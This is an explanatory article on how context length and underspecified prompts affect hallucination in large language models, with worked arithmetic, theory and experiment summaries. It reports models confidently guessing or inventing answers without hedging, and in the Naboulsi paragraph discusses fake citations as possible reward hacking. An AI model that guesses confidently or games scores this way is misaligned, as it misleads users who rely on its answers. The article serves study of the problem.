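# Context length and hallucination in large language models: how the information in a prompt affects output quality and fabrication

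## What a context window is and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. A model's answer draws on what it learned in training and on the prompt, which is the question plus any instructions, documents or earlier conversation that come with it. When neither contains the needed information, the model can still produce an answer that reads as fluently as a correct one. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination. How often this happens depends partly on whether the prompt omits something essential and whether the relevant fact stands alone or among hundreds of pages of other material.

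### From prompt to answer

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that a token is about four characters for Gemini models and that 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds. Nothing in the loop itself checks whether a sentence is true, so the model can generate a false date by the same procedure as a correct one.

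A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favors the top candidates. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of $T = 1$ are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token's probability rises to 87% at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 51% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the model picks the top token every time. This makes answers repeatable but not necessarily accurate, though people sometimes confuse the two. If the most probable continuation is wrong, a temperature near zero produces the same wrong answer on every run.

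Some of the newest models no longer let users choose the temperature. GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom temperatures or report token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Claude Fable 5 requires the temperature to be 1.0 or left unset, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a specification page from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. An experiment that fixed the temperature at zero on an older model therefore cannot run unchanged on these models.

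Attention connects the next token to the earlier ones. At each position, the model computes a weight for every token up to that point. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the model mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. It repeats this through many layers, each with many sets of weights computed in parallel. This is how a number on page 3 of an attached document can end up in the answer. Because the weights must sum to one, irrelevant text can in principle draw weight away from the relevant passage.

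Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that stay fixed while the model answers. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from these alone. Its context is everything it can read while answering: instructions, documents, earlier conversation and its own output so far. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026 for the model of that name, so a correct answer about an event in November 2026 has to come from context or a lucky guess. When the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, nothing in the way the model generates text guarantees that its answer will follow the context.

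### How much fits

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts as context. In late 2026, the leading developers all offer windows of roughly one million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for each of its four current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to the small Haiku 5.5, with up to 128,000 tokens of output. OpenAI lists 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, of which at most 922,000 can be input, leaving room for the maximum output of 128,000. Google's *Long context* gives "1 million or more" for many Gemini models. The software site AI Toolbox lists 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output, for the Gemini 4 models.

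Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages. *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, by the model benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, equates a million tokens with 1,500 pages because it assumes full A4 sheets.

Many people have a smaller window than these figures suggest, because consumer apps can allow fewer tokens than developers get for the same model family. The Gemini app allows 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, according to AI Toolbox, or about 80 pages at Anthropic's ratio. Older models also had smaller windows. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4 at 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI lists GPT-5.2 at 400,000. An experiment that filled Opus 4's window would fill a fifth of Opus 5.5's.

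Filling a context window also costs money. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, so a prompt of maximum length costs about $18, excluding output. This is one reason to use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and puts only those in the prompt.

The context window limits how much text a model can accept. Researchers use the term effective context length for the longest input at which a model still does a given task acceptably. This length is often shorter than the window, and it varies by task.

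### False, or merely unsupported

Researchers judge answers by two standards, usually called *factuality* and *faithfulness*. An answer fails on factuality if it is false about the world, and on faithfulness if the supplied material does not support it.

An example from *FaithBench* (2024), a test of model-written summaries, shows the difference between being faithful to a passage and being true. If the passage claims that water has a smell, the answer "water is odorless" is true, but *FaithBench* counts it as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. The answer "water has a smell" follows the passage but is false. Many textbook examples don't show this difference. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports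 that the regulator approved it in 2019. That summary is both unfaithful to the article and false.

Researchers have not always used "hallucination" to cover both unfaithfulness to the source and factual error. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness, so a false statement that matches the source would not count. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) includes both kinds of error. It also describes an older division into "intrinsic" errors, which conflict with the source, and "extrinsic" errors, which cannot be verified against either the source or outside knowledge. These schemes only partly overlap, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* concludes that the field is still working out its categories. Published hallucination rates are comparable only if the teams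 applied the same standard, which they often did not.

The right standard depends on the task. A contract summary should be faithful to the contract, even to a clause that misstates the law, but someone who attaches an outdated leaflet to a medical question presumably wants the truth. In ordinary conversation, adding a true fact from outside the prompt is not an error. *HAD* (2025), which trains models to detect hallucinations, counts unsupported additions as "baseless information" only where the task requires strict adherence to the given context.

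Fabrication is narrower than hallucination. A model fabricates when it invents a specific fact, source or entity, such as a court case that never took place or a figure that appears in none of the documents. Misreading a table is a hallucination by the second standard but not a fabrication, because the model has invented nothing. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar category, "context fabrication", for content that goes beyond what the prompt or the retrieved material covers. Instead of fabricating, a model can abstain by declining to answer, replying that the answer is unknown, or requesting the missing information.

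### One question in four prompts

Consider a made-up product, the Tarn C40 chest freezer, and an owner whose compressor has failed.

The owner first types, "How long is the warranty?" The prompt is underspecified because it names no product and the answer depends on the product. The useful reply is to ask which product the owner means. A model may instead answer that warranties usually last a year or two, which is generic but not false. Or it may assume a particular product without saying so and give a definite figure, which can be right only by luck.

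The second attempt is "How long does the maker's warranty cover the compressor of a Tarn C40 chest freezer bought new in Canada in 2025?" This question is specific enough to have exactly one correct answer, but the prompt does not contain it, so the model must rely on parametric knowledge. That may be enough for a famous product, but for an obscure one, five years and ten years are both plausible continuations, and the model may produce either. The added detail can even make an invented answer more convincing, since the answer will repeat the model number and the country.

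Next the owner attaches the right passage: "C40 and C60: compressor, seven years from purchase; all other parts, two years." This is sufficient context, meaning that it contains enough information to answer the question, but the answer can still be wrong. The model may give the two-year term for other parts. It may answer five years because that figure was more common in its training text. It may correctly answer seven years but add that the owner must register the freezer within 30 days, a condition that is common in real warranties but absent from this passage. And if the maker has since changed its terms, an answer that matches the passage will be false.

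In the fourth prompt, the same passage sits inside 200,000 tokens of other text: manuals for other freezers, service bulletins, and a 2021 edition of the C40 warranty that gave the compressor five years. All the earlier errors remain possible, along with new ones. The model may miss the passage and reply that the documents contain no answer. It may copy "five years" from the old edition, which is a distractor (text that resembles the needed evidence but doesn't answer the question). Or it may miss both and produce "nine years", a figure that appears nowhere in the prompt. A test that only marks answers right or wrong scores all three as zero, although only the last is a fabrication.

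### Counting the errors

Telling these failures apart takes more than one number. Imagine a test of 100 questions about a set of documents that contain the answers to only 80 of them. The table gives hypothetical results for three runs of the same model: one with short documents, one with the same documents plus an instruction to abstain when unsure, and one with the original instructions but much longer documents.

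| | Short documents | Short, told to abstain when unsure | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 answerable questions: correct / wrong / abstained | 64 / 12 / 4 | 56 / 4 / 20 | 48 / 12 / 20 |
| 20 unanswerable questions: invented answer / abstained | 10 / 10 | 2 / 18 | 10 / 10 |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Coverage | 86% | 62% | 70% |
| Selective risk | 22 of 86 = 26% | 6 of 62 = 10% | 22 of 70 = 31% |
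| Fabrication rate | 10 of 20 = 50% | 2 of 20 = 10% | 10 of 20 = 50% |

Coverage is the share of all questions that the model attempts. In the first run it attempts 86 questions (64 + 12 + 10). Selective risk is the share of those attempts that are wrong, which is 22 out of 86 (12 + 10) in this run. The fabrication rate is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model invents an answer.

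With the instruction to abstain, selective risk falls from 26% to 10% because the model attempts 24 fewer questions, not because it has learned anything new. Without the instruction, it answered 16 of those questions incorrectly and eight correctly. In the extreme case, a model that attempts only one question out of 100 and gets it right has a selective risk of zero and a coverage of 1%. Whether abstaining more often is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

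The third run is the most relevant to long inputs. Accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, but the model fabricates exactly as often as before, because all 16 lost answers became abstentions. Someone could easily misreport this drop as more hallucination. Even selective risk is misleading here. It rises from 26% to 31% only because the model makes fewer attempts, while the number of wrong answers stays at 22.

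The fabrication rate has its own limitation, because it excludes the 12 wrong answers to answerable questions, and some of those may also be inventions, like the nine-year warranty. Its advantage is that when the documents contain no answer, a definite answer cannot be a misreading of the right passage. Measuring the rate therefore requires a test that includes unanswerable questions.

### Three claims

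Three claims about prompts and hallucination are common, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. *Thin prompts produce generic answers.* Testing this means comparing answers across many users, prompts or runs, since nobody can see from a single answer that a hundred other people received nearly the same one. Accuracy is little help, because a generic answer is often true.

2. *Fabrication rises as the input nears the limit of the context window.* The claim runs together two things, the length of the input and its closeness to the limit. At 200,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4 is at its limit and Opus 5.5 has four fifths of its window left. Good scores for finding facts do not settle the matter either. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for Gemini's window, but retrieval means finding something that is in the text. The figure leaves open what the model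 does when the text has no answer.

3. *Detailed prompts or retrieval cure both problems.* The freezer owner's second prompt was as detailed as anyone could ask and still left the model to guess. Retrieval would help if the search returned the current warranty. If it returned the 2021 edition, the model could give a faithful answer, with a source to cite, that was two years short.

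## Theory: why missing information leads to guesses and long inputs weaken evidence

The freezer owner who typed "How long is the warranty?" had one product in mind, but the prompt fitted thousands. A smaller case makes the arithmetic easier. Someone types "When was the bridge completed?" with no other context. Suppose three bridges are plausible, and that people who type this mean the first with probability 0.5, the second with 0.3 and the third with 0.2. Suppose also that the model has learned all three dates. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ a reading of it and $y$ an answer, then

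$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

This is a mixture of three dates, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its uncertainty is $-\sum p \log_2 p$, or about 1.49 bits. A model that always gives the first date is right half the time, and no other single-date answer does better. Sampling from the mixture does worse, matching the user's meaning only $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 38\%$ of the time.

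A more knowledgeable model has the same 50% ceiling, because only the user knows which bridge they mean. A follow-up question can raise that ceiling. An answer to "Which bridge?" removes all 1.49 bits of uncertainty. An answer to "Do you mean the first one?" removes one bit, and the model's best guess is then right 80% of the time. The model can also list all three dates.

Actual accuracy can fall below this ceiling for two reasons. First, the model may misremember the dates. If it recalls each date correctly only 80% of the time, the best guess is right 40% of the time. Second, the model learns how likely each bridge is from its training text, which may cover a famous bridge far more than the one the user means. If only 20% of users mean the bridge the model rates most likely, its guess is right at most 20% of the time.

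Information can also be missing because the model's context is too short to include it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Its only input in both cases is "out of", so if the two sentences are equally common, its error rate is at least one half.

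### Why the model guesses instead of asking

A model could ask which bridge the user means, but models often guess a date instead. When asked only "What does PGGB stand for?" in November 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each invented an expansion, one of which was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) open with this example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in *Nature*. They trace the habit of guessing to two stages of development. In pretraining, a developer fits a model to a huge body of text, which produces a *base model*. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model to be useful and uses test scores to decide what to keep.

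The pretraining half extends a bound that Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that statements it rates at 20% are true about 20% of the time. For facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, a calibrated base model must hallucinate at roughly the rate at which such facts appear exactly once in the training text. The original bound applies to a narrow setting in which, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, the model generates statements without a prompt and a "fact" is anything the source of the training documents might contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it produced a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks. The later version adds prompts and abstention.

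The proof turns a generator into a classifier. Anyone can use a language model to judge whether an answer is valid, by checking whether the model gives it a probability above some threshold. So if validity is hard to judge, valid answers must be hard to generate. Let $\text{err}$ be the share of generated answers that are wrong, and $\text{err}_{iiv}$ the classifier's error rate on a test that is half valid answers and half errors ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

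$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{iiv} - \frac{\max|V|}{\min|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ count the valid and wrong answers to a prompt and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

A model whose training text omits a person's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. There are two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 errors, and $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore $2 \times 0.5 - 2/364$, or 99.5%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

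For a whole collection of such facts, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $sr$ the share of them whose question occurs only once, the bound becomes

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

with 99% probability. Kalai and colleagues summarize this as follows: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, expect hallucinations on at least 20% of them. That is roughly right only for very large collections. With a billion examples and $\delta = 0$ the bound is 19%, and with a million it is 8%. With 10,000 it is negative, so it rules nothing out.

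These results do not prove that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed table and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it isn't calibrated in their sense. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and Tian (2025) address a different result, that any language model fails on infinitely many inputs. They prove that enough good training data can still make the probability of hallucination negligible. The once-only bound doesn't explain the invented references that models are known for, since most publications are mentioned in several places and few references should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause there is a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

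Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but the second half of the argument is that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else. A guess at the bridge that is right half the time scores 0.5 points on average, while asking "Which bridge?" scores zero. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than asking.

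Now subtract a penalty $L = t/(1-t)$ for each error. A guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive only if $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint has 2 here, a misprint.)

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty per error | Average score, 50% guess | Average score, 80% guess | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
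| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. This can rank a model that guesses above one that makes fewer errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

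The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it may not explain how real models behave. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess when it finds nothing, since an invented answer still scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. A better objection concerns how benchmarks influence models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes between training on a benchmark's questions and only using its scores to choose which model to release. New scoring rules affect the choice of model, but they affect training only where the benchmark is also used as training data. If models learn to guess mainly from rewards that no leaderboard uses, fixing leaderboards will help slowly or not much.

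Telling models the stakes also helps less than the argument would suggest. Kalai and colleagues appended the scoring rule to each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than always abstaining. Either they overestimate their chances of being right or they keep answering out of habit despite the instruction. The same experiment does support the narrower point about incentives, because a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a safeguard that helped when errors were penalized. With this safeguard, the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's score under plain accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but raised its score with a stated penalty of 1 from 0.46 to 0.55.

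*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports a more direct test on 900 questions and twelve versions of open models at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised it by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Both results would be expected if training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to invent a source is strongest, and it did not. The paper's answer to its title question is "possibly, but not proven". Training models to follow instructions could produce the same results, since such models will supply sources when asked. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

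Some guesses may also occur because a model loses information internally, which has little to do with incentives. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports that some internal components of a model carry information that a question is unanswerable, but that part of this information is lost when the model combines their contributions into a decision to answer or abstain.

The bridge question falls outside Kalai and colleagues' theorems, which assess an answer using only the prompt and response. The 2025 preprint lists hidden context as a limitation, since a user who asks about phones may mean landlines. The argument about scoring still applies, though. If a grader knows which bridge the user meant and gives no credit for asking, a guess with a 50% chance of being right still scores higher on average than asking.

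### Why the default answer is a generic one

Incentives to guess do not explain why the guesses resemble each other. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the people who rate answers. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and training pushes the language model toward high-reward answers. Psychologists have long found that people prefer familiar, easily processed text. If raters do too, the reward includes a bonus for typicality:

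$$R(y) = m(y) + \alpha \log b(y)$$

Here $m(y)$ is the real merit of answer $y$, $b(y)$ is the base model's probability for it (a stand-in for how typical it is), and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. RLHF maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the new model has moved from the base model. The standard solution to that problem gives the new model's probabilities $p(y)$, up to a constant factor:

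$$p(y) \propto b(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting the biased reward turns the bonus into a power, because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log b(y)} = b(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$:

$$p(y) \propto b(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{m(y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent greater than 1. Suppose a base model has three equally good coffee jokes, which it tells with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2, so the probabilities are squared to give 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Two people who ask for a joke now hear the same one 50% of the time, up from 38%. For answers of equal merit, this is the same as halving the temperature, except that the user cannot turn it back up because the sharpening is in the model's parameters.

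The result applies to prompts with little detail because it assumes that the candidate answers have equal merit. "Tell me a coffee joke" gives the model no reason to prefer one joke, so more typical jokes are more likely. Suppose the user adds a requirement that only the third joke meets, and that this raises its merit $m$ by $2\beta$. The third joke's weight then grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the shares become 0.39, 0.14 and 0.47, which makes the least typical joke the most likely. Detail should therefore make answers less generic, but only if it changes which answer is best.

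Zhang and colleagues estimated the strength of the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher likelihood tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. This is decent evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't determine the exponent, which also depends on the developer's choice of $\beta$. The estimates also use the average likelihood per token, while the derivation uses the likelihood of the whole answer.

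Typicality bias is probably not the only cause either. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose among three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Over 200 calls, it chose them with frequencies of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01. If the base model had matched the requested probabilities, producing this result would take an exponent between 7 and 8. A bigger problem for the theory is that Mistral-7B shows the same collapse, although its developer describes training it on example answers with no RLHF. In OLMo-2, a model family with published intermediate stages, about two fifths of the total drift from the requested probabilities occurred before any training on preferences.

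Training can make a model's answers more varied or less varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that fitting a model to a finite set of examples can leave it either less or more varied than its target, depending on where it starts. On programming problems, some of the four models they tested started out less varied than humans and others more varied, and further training moved them toward the human level.

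### How length thins attention

A long prompt can contain the answer and still leave the model with weak evidence. Each set of attention weights, called a head, gives every token a score and converts scores to weights with *softmax*, the formula that also produces next-token probabilities. If one relevant token scores $s$ and the other $n-1$ tokens score zero, the relevant token's weight is

$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n - 1}$$

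With $s = 10$, the relevant token gets about 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens and 10% among 200,000, although the token itself is unchanged. For comparison, the table includes two score gaps from Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each of the model's attention heads on a file of about 4,000 tokens (*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, 2024). The weights for these gaps are the most that a single token could get.

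| Score gap | 1,000 tokens | 32,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69 (average Gemma 2B head) | 23% | 0.9% | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| 10 (illustration) | 96% | 41% | 10% | 2% |
| 14.78 (widest Gemma 2B head) | more than 99% | 99% | 93% | 72% |

The average attention head could not single out one token even in a short document, while the widest could nearly do so across a million tokens. So it matters whether the heads that retrieve information are among those that can focus sharply.

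Veličković and colleagues prove that attention must become diluted when inputs are long enough. For any weight, however small, there is an input length at which no token gets more than that weight. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, continuous layers, a temperature above zero and heads that attend to the whole input. But one head in the larger Gemma 7B had a gap of 32.74, for which the bound limits the weights only beyond 100 trillion tokens. In practice, problems may start much sooner, when inputs are longer than those a head was trained on. The researchers trained a single-head network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384.

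The single-head example simplifies what a large model does. Real models have many heads over many layers, and a later layer can amplify a weak signal. Evidence is also usually spread over several tokens. If 50 tokens of the warranty passage each scored 10, they would together hold 85% of the weight among 200,000 tokens. The other tokens do not all score zero, however, and their scores can matter more than their number. Adding one distractor that also scores 10 to the 1,000-token prompt lowers the relevant token's weight from 96% to 49%. It would take about 22,000 additional irrelevant tokens to lower it as much. The freezer owner's outdated 2021 warranty could therefore weaken the evidence more than a few hundred pages of service bulletins would.

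Dilution is a property of standard softmax, and designers can change it. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the score gap must grow with the logarithm of the input length for a token to hold a fixed share of the weight. To keep that share at 96% as the input grows from 1,000 tokens to a million, the gap must rise from 10 to about 16.9. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failed retrieval at the million-token scale to dilution. It considers multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, and shortlisting documents before the model attends to them. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that softmax over only the $k$ highest-scoring tokens does not disperse as the input grows. With a gap of 10, a head that keeps the top 1,000 of 200,000 tokens again gives the relevant one 96% of the weight,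 provided it is among those 1,000. If it isn't, its weight is exactly zero, and retrieval carries the same risk of excluding relevant text.

The formula depends on the number of tokens, not the size of the window, so it doesn't support the claim that fabrication rises near the window's limit, such as when it is 90% full. Dilution also leads to invented answers only if the model tends to guess, because a model that fails to use the relevant passage can still abstain.

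### Where the evidence sits

Position also matters because a token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so early tokens feed into more of the computation. With three tokens and equal scores, the first receives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 from the three positions, while the last receives only 1/3, from itself. This restriction also means that if the question comes after a document, the model processes the document's tokens without access to the question.

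Training and the way a model encodes position can also favor tokens at either the beginning or the end of the prompt. In a long input, even a modest position effect can greatly reduce the weight a relevant token receives. For example, if position alone lowers that token's score from 10 to 8 in a 32,000-token input where every other token scores 0, its weight drops from 41% to 9%.

In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and Awada (2025) bound how much the order of passages can affect a model's yes-or-no judgment when order should not matter. They measure how far the probability the model assigns to the judgment strays from its average over all orderings of the same $n$ passages. If moving a passage from rank $t$ to rank $t+1$ shifts the log-odds of the judgment by at most an amount proportional to $1/t$, the average deviation grows no faster than $\log n$. The bound levels off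 if sensitivity fades faster than $1/t$, and grows as a power of $n$ if it fades more slowly. The theorem does not identify which positions are most affected, so it cannot by itself predict that models will neglect the middle of a document.

### How much evidence an answer needs

Chlon and colleagues also connect evidence to hallucination through information theory. If a judgment starts with probability $q$ of being right and the user wants probability $p$, the prompt must supply at least

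$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

bits. For a target of 95%, that is 0.7 bits from a starting point of 50%, 2.9 bits from 10% and 6.0 bits from 1%. Unlikely truths need more support. If five-year compressor warranties are common and seven-year ones rare, a passage that states seven years has to move the model further than one that states five.

The proposed rule is to answer when the estimated information covers the requirement, and otherwise to abstain or look for more evidence. One test kept the prompt at four passages and varied how many of them supported the answer, from zero to three. The fitted slope implies that more supporting passages reduced hallucinations by about 14 percentage points. The model also attempted 37.5 points more of the questions. Since the number of passages never changed, the gain came from their content. However, the theory covers only judgments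 that can be marked right or wrong. The estimate also needs a reference for the right answer, such as labeled data or a trusted checker, which a person asking a chatbot about a freezer usually doesn't have.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) proves several limits on controlling hallucination, each under stated conditions. It also finds that, for a fixed body of authorized evidence such as a set of supplied documents, there is a definite answer to whether a response stays within what the evidence entails. A program can compute that answer if the number of claims is finite and there is a procedure for deciding what follows from the evidence.

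### What remains to be measured

The bridge probabilities, the exponent of 2 and the score of 10 are all made up. The real values depend on how often a given model responds with a clarifying question, how similar its answers to different users are, and how much accuracy it loses when a prompt grows but the evidence stays the same. Nobody can derive these from the architecture, and a developer can change them all between releases.

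## Experiments that remove or add detail in the prompt

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models ask for clarification instead of guessing. The researchers took 142 factual questions with known answers and deleted the words that identified their subject. A question about which tribe Geronimo led, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They put both versions to five open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and registered their hypotheses before scoring any replies. Watson and colleagues had already linked underspecified questions to hallucination in a correlational study of 369,837 queries, but vague questions might also be harder. Comparing two versions of the same question removes that problem.

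The table shows what happened to the 710 replies to each version (142 questions for each of five models).

| | Full question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 425 (59.9%) | 226 (31.8%) |
| Wrong | 273 (38.5%) | 245 (34.5%) |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 12 (1.7%) | 239 (33.7%) |
| Selective risk | 273 of 698 = 39.1% | 245 of 471 = 52.0% |

The models asked instead of answering in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest. Guesses were wrong more often than answers to the full questions, yet the share of prompts that ended in a wrong answer fell slightly because two changes nearly cancelled out. The published counts imply that the models asked or declined on about 229 shortened questions whose full versions they had answered. About 106 of those earlier answers were wrong and 123 right, so asking or declining removed errors and correct answers in similar numbers.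 On another 469 pairs, where a model answered both versions, 97 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, which added 77 errors. Subtracting 106 from the 273 errors on the full questions and adding 77 gives roughly the 245 in the table. Both changes reduced the number of correct answers.

The same counts suggest that the rise from 39.1% to 52.0% slightly understates the effect. The models were more likely to ask about questions that they got wrong even when given the full version, so the ones they answered were easier than average. On the 469 pairs, the error rate rose from about 36% to 52%.

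A user would have had trouble spotting the guesses, because 75.3% of all wrong answers, to either version, contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to the shortened questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to the full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The model named the subject it had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions. These results fit the argument that scoring rewards guesses, but the experiment cannot test that argument because it did not vary the models' training.

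An answer can count as wrong in this study and still be true. The answer key still listed Geronimo's tribe, so "Lakota" would count as wrong although it is true of Sitting Bull. The shortened questions also vary in difficulty. Some give almost no information about the answer and others still narrow it a great deal, which helps explain how the models got 48% of their guesses right. Sadi and colleagues did not measure how much information each deletion removed, so the 52.0% error rate averages over questions missing very different amounts. Fourteen questions referred to multiple-choice options that neither version showed. Excluding them lowers the error rates to 34.1% for the full questions and 48.8% for the shortened ones, so a gap remains.

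The labels also had to be corrected. Two raters had agreed closely, but both had marked most requests for clarification as wrong answers. The team noticed this after scoring and, with AI assistance, reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, 238 of them to shortened questions. If all 238 had counted as errors, selective risk on those questions would have been about 68%. The change follows the study's own rubric, and the team published every altered label, but it shows how much a result about guessing depends on whether graders count requests for clarification as errors or abstentions.

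How often models ask questions may differ for other models or settings. The study included no proprietary models. It also instructed every model to answer "accurately and concisely", which may discourage questions.

### Requirements that nobody stated

Most prompts identify their subject. More often, they omit something the answer should contain, as when the instructions for a travel assistant never mention visas. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied such omissions in three tasks: advising travelers, explaining code and writing product descriptions. For each task, they drew 20 requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of models' mistakes. At least one of three people considered each requirement important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20, in rotation, so that every requirement was present as often as it was absent. Scripts or a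 language model checked the answers against all 20. In a sample, the model's judgments matched human ones 95.6% of the time.

Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which answers met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely. In 41.1% of cases, a model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so stating it would have improved the rate by almost nothing. In other cases, the rate fell by as much as 93.1 points. Models did best with unstated rules about format, such as opening with a summary, which they almost always met in 70.7% of cases. The figure was only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as warning about bad weather. Prompt writers are probably also most likely to forget these conditional requirements.

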